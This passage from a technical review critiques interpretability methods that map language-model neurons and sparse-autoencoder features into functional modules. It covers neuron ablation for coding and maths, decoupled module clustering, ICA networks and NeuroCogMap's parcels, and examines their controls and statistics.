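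The zeros on HumanEval+ are suspicious because a model that can no longer program should not still solve 74% of the problems in MBPP+, which also asks for short Python functions. Removing five neurons per layer may have changed something narrower than programming ability, such as whether the model answers in the form HumanEval+ expects. The result for the filtered set is more convincing because accuracy collapsed on both programming tests and held up much better on other tests.

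A narrower test also supports the method. Wang and colleagues ranked neurons using 1,000 Python statements that contain comprehensions, a compact way of building lists. When they suppressed the top ten neurons per layer, the number of MBPP+ answers with a comprehension fell from 55 to 16. Suppressing neurons chosen for programming in general lowered it only to 44.

Choosing neurons by the lower bound seemed to help more on mathematics in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Suppressing the top 1% of neurons in each layer reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 86.40% to 56.80% when they were chosen by the lower bound, and to 73.95% when they were chosen by plain average. If the answers contained hundreds of thousands of tokens, the two lists should have been almost identical. The gap would then mean that accuracy depends heavily on a few neurons near the cutoff, so either list would be fragile.

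The clearest advantage of the method is that it needs little computation. Scoring adds about 0.63 times the computation of running the model, while two gradient methods added about 144 times in the same setting. But the method worked poorly for attention, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because different domains share more of their attention units than of their neurons. The arbitrary choice of coordinates could also explain the weak results, since their attention units are the value coordinates within heads.

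### Dividing neurons into modules

Ranking neurons requires choosing a domain first, such as programming, while researchers who map a network try to discover the domains as well. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) build a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each text, and record how active each neuron is on each text compared with its own average. They then sort the neurons and texts into $K$ modules at the same time, so that the neurons in each module are especially active on its texts.

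If module $k$ contains $|U_k|$ neurons and $|S_k|$ texts, the method looks for the division that maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = \xi \cdot B, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k|\,|S_k|}}$$

where $\xi$ is the average activity within modules and $B$ is high when the modules have similar sizes. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to the module where it raises $\mathcal{L}$ most, then does the same for the texts, and repeats until nothing moves.

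These rules determine much of the resulting map. Yu and colleagues choose $K$ themselves, from 5 to 20. Every neuron must belong to exactly one module, so the modules are "decoupled" even if the model's functions overlap. They present this one-module rule as a simplification that captures each neuron's main role.

The balance term also strongly favours modules of similar size. With 100 neurons, 100 texts and two modules, an equal division gives $B = 2{,}500$. A division into one module with 10 neurons and 10 texts and another with 90 of each gives $B \approx 198$. The unequal division can therefore score higher only if the activity within its modules is more than 12 times as high. If a model had a small specialised module, this method would probably enlarge it or merge it with another module.

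Yu and colleagues applied the method to three Qwen2.5 models. With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter version, $\xi$ was 0.702. A rough calculation, not from their paper, suggests that the same sorting would give about 0.13 on pure noise with 1,400 texts, so the modules reflect real differences in activity. Shuffling each neuron's values across the texts and repeating the search would give the exact figure for noise.

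Their method beat five standard clustering methods on $\mathcal{L}$, which is unsurprising because none of the others is designed to maximise it. A better test used the average activity of each module to predict a text's task type. With ten modules, a logistic regression was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the best of the other methods. Random groups of neurons would be a useful further comparison, because random neurons did well in the probing studies.

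A language model named each module by summarising the texts that activate it, producing names such as "Algorithmic Programming". With 20 modules instead of ten, "Writing" split into creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues see this as a hierarchy inside the model they studied. It may also be a hierarchy in the texts, because dividing a varied collection into more groups usually produces finer topics.

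In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied independent component analysis, a method from brain imaging that separates mixed signals into sources that are as independent as possible. They extracted ten template networks from one set of texts and checked how often similar networks appeared in new texts, 100 from each of four types. They use "neurons" to mean the numbers an MLP block adds to the hidden dimensions, which differs from the usage in this report.

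A network counted as similar if it overlapped a template by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The matches in Liu and colleagues' tables total 2,716 for GPT-2, 648 for Qwen2.5-3B and 19 for ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so that ten components are too few. The result would fit equally well if the networks were particular to GPT-2. Repeating the analysis with more components and longer texts would distinguish the two explanations.

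### NeuroCogMap's 270 parcels

The most ambitious map so far uses the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, built it for Gemma 2 2B and made similar maps of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B:

1. They collected 5,683 papers about language models and extracted a list of 45 capabilities, such as verification and causal reasoning, with datasets that test each one.
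2. They ran the model on these datasets and recorded the average activity of every feature in each sentence of the answers. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with 16,384 features each, or 425,984 in total.
3. They discarded features that were active in 3% of the sentences or fewer, then the less selective half of those that remained.
4. They grouped features with similar patterns of activity into "parcels", a term from brain mapping.
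5. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, named and described each parcel from keywords, the datasets involved and 50 strongly activating examples.

The third step removes much of what makes SAE features useful. A feature for one disease or one programming library would rarely be active in as many as 3% of sentences from such a varied collection. The map therefore covers broad, frequent functions and can't show rare ones, even if the model has them.

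For the grouping, the cost of assigning feature $j$ in layer $\ell_j$ to parcel $p$ is

$$J(j,p) = 1 - \cos(z_j, \mu_p) + 0.01\sum_{\ell} r_{p,\ell}\,|\ell - \ell_j|$$

where $z_j$ describes the feature's activity, $\mu_p$ is the parcel's average, and $r_{p,\ell}$ is the share of the parcel's features in layer $\ell$. The last term favours parcels whose features are in nearby layers. If all of a parcel's features were in layer 5, a feature from layer 15 would pay an extra 0.1. Any tendency of parcels to occupy neighbouring layers is therefore partly built in.

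To choose the number of parcels, Sun and colleagues tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 300 and gave each number $k$ a score that amounts to

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{4\,T_k + 3\,D_k + 3\,(1 - O_k)}{10}$$

Here $T_k$ measures how tight the clusters are compared with clusters in data without structure, $D_k$ is a language model's rating of the descriptions, and $O_k$ is the share of descriptions that repeat one another. The score was highest at 270.

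That number depends heavily on the procedure and lies near the top of the range that Sun and colleagues tried. They rescaled each part of the score to run from 0 for its lowest value among the candidates to 1 for its highest, so adding 400 as a candidate could change the scores of all the others. The rescaling also removes any indication of whether the clusters are much tighter than in structureless data, and keeps only which size does best. They varied some other settings and report 16 combinations. They say they used the ratings only to choose a suitable level of detail, not to validate the map.

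The most informative control in NeuroCogMap tests the descriptions of its parcels. A language model read the descriptions and predicted which parcels would be most active for examples from 40 datasets that were not used to build the map. It did significantly better with NeuroCogMap's parcels than with randomly formed clusters, groups of neurons or keywords alone, so the parcels have coherent contents that can be put into words. This doesn't establish that there are about 270 of them, since 150 or 500 parcels might pass the same test.

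Another check is much easier to pass, because texts that strongly activate the same group of features are likely to be similar even if the group has no natural boundary. For each parcel, they took the ten texts that activated it most and measured how similar these were to one another and to the texts of other parcels. Similarity averaged 0.638 within parcels and 0.433 between them. The reported test statistic is the largest possible for 270 parcels, which means that similarity was higher within every parcel than between it and the others.

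Sun and colleagues also intervened on the parcels by adding all of a parcel's feature directions to the residual stream while the model answered up to 100 questions. They measured whether the answers moved closer to the parcel's description. They tried several strengths, kept the highest score for each question and left out answers that did not change, which makes success more likely. If an intervention has no systematic effect, each strength has about an even chance of moving the answer slightly closer, and with four independent strengths at least one would do so 94% of the time. Measuring the success rate of parcels paired with the wrong descriptions would show how much of the effect is real.

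A different intervention did use unrelated parcels as a control. Suppressing the parcels linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers on that capability's tests more than suppressing the unrelated ones did. But the links came partly from similar interventions, so this is mainly evidence that the effects are repeatable.

To compare the three models, Sun and colleagues matched parcels by their descriptions. They used a text comparison to pick five candidates and GPT-OSS-20B to choose the one closest in function. They reported that matched parcels were far more likely than random pairs to have identical or similar functions. This result is nearly circular because they chose the pairs for their similar descriptions, although three human annotators also checked 100 of the pairs.

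The comparison of activity is better evidence. On new sentences, a parcel's activity in one model predicted its partner's activity in another much better than it predicted a random parcel's. Two parcels that both respond to mathematics would pass this test, so the result is stronger evidence that the models share topics than that they share mechanisms. The maps also differ in coverage, and the one for Gemma 2 9B uses only three of the model's layers.

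### What a map shows that a list does not

Some findings require complete coverage. Voita and colleagues could locate dead neurons in the first half of the network because they had counted every layer. A list of interesting neurons would have omitted them. Yu and colleagues could compare how many neurons each module has at each depth. In Qwen2.5-3B, they found the neurons for information retrieval mainly in the lower layers and those for mathematics and code deeper in the model.

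A map can also show which functions share units, if its rules allow sharing. NeuroCogMap links each capability to a weighted set of parcels, so two capabilities can use the same parcel. Yu and colleagues' modules can't overlap, so their map can't show the shared units for agreement that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found, or whether other functions also share units.

Maps are much worse at showing how the parts work together. A map based on when units are active might put all the heads of GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit in one region for names, without showing the order that makes the circuit work.

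NeuroCogMap calculates connections between parcels from the weights. For each pair of features, it measures how well the output direction of the earlier one matches the input direction of the later one, then averages over all pairs in the two parcels. With 100 features in each parcel, a single perfect match among 10,000 pairs adds only 0.0001 to the average. The calculation also ignores the attention heads, which can carry a feature to another token and change its direction.

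A region's role can reverse from one kind of input to another. Sun and colleagues found that a parcel of Gemma 2 2B named "Country Identification" was more active during false answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but more active during true answers on NQ-Open, a set of plain factual questions. Suppressing the parcel would therefore seem a sensible way to reduce false answers on TruthfulQA but not on NQ-Open.
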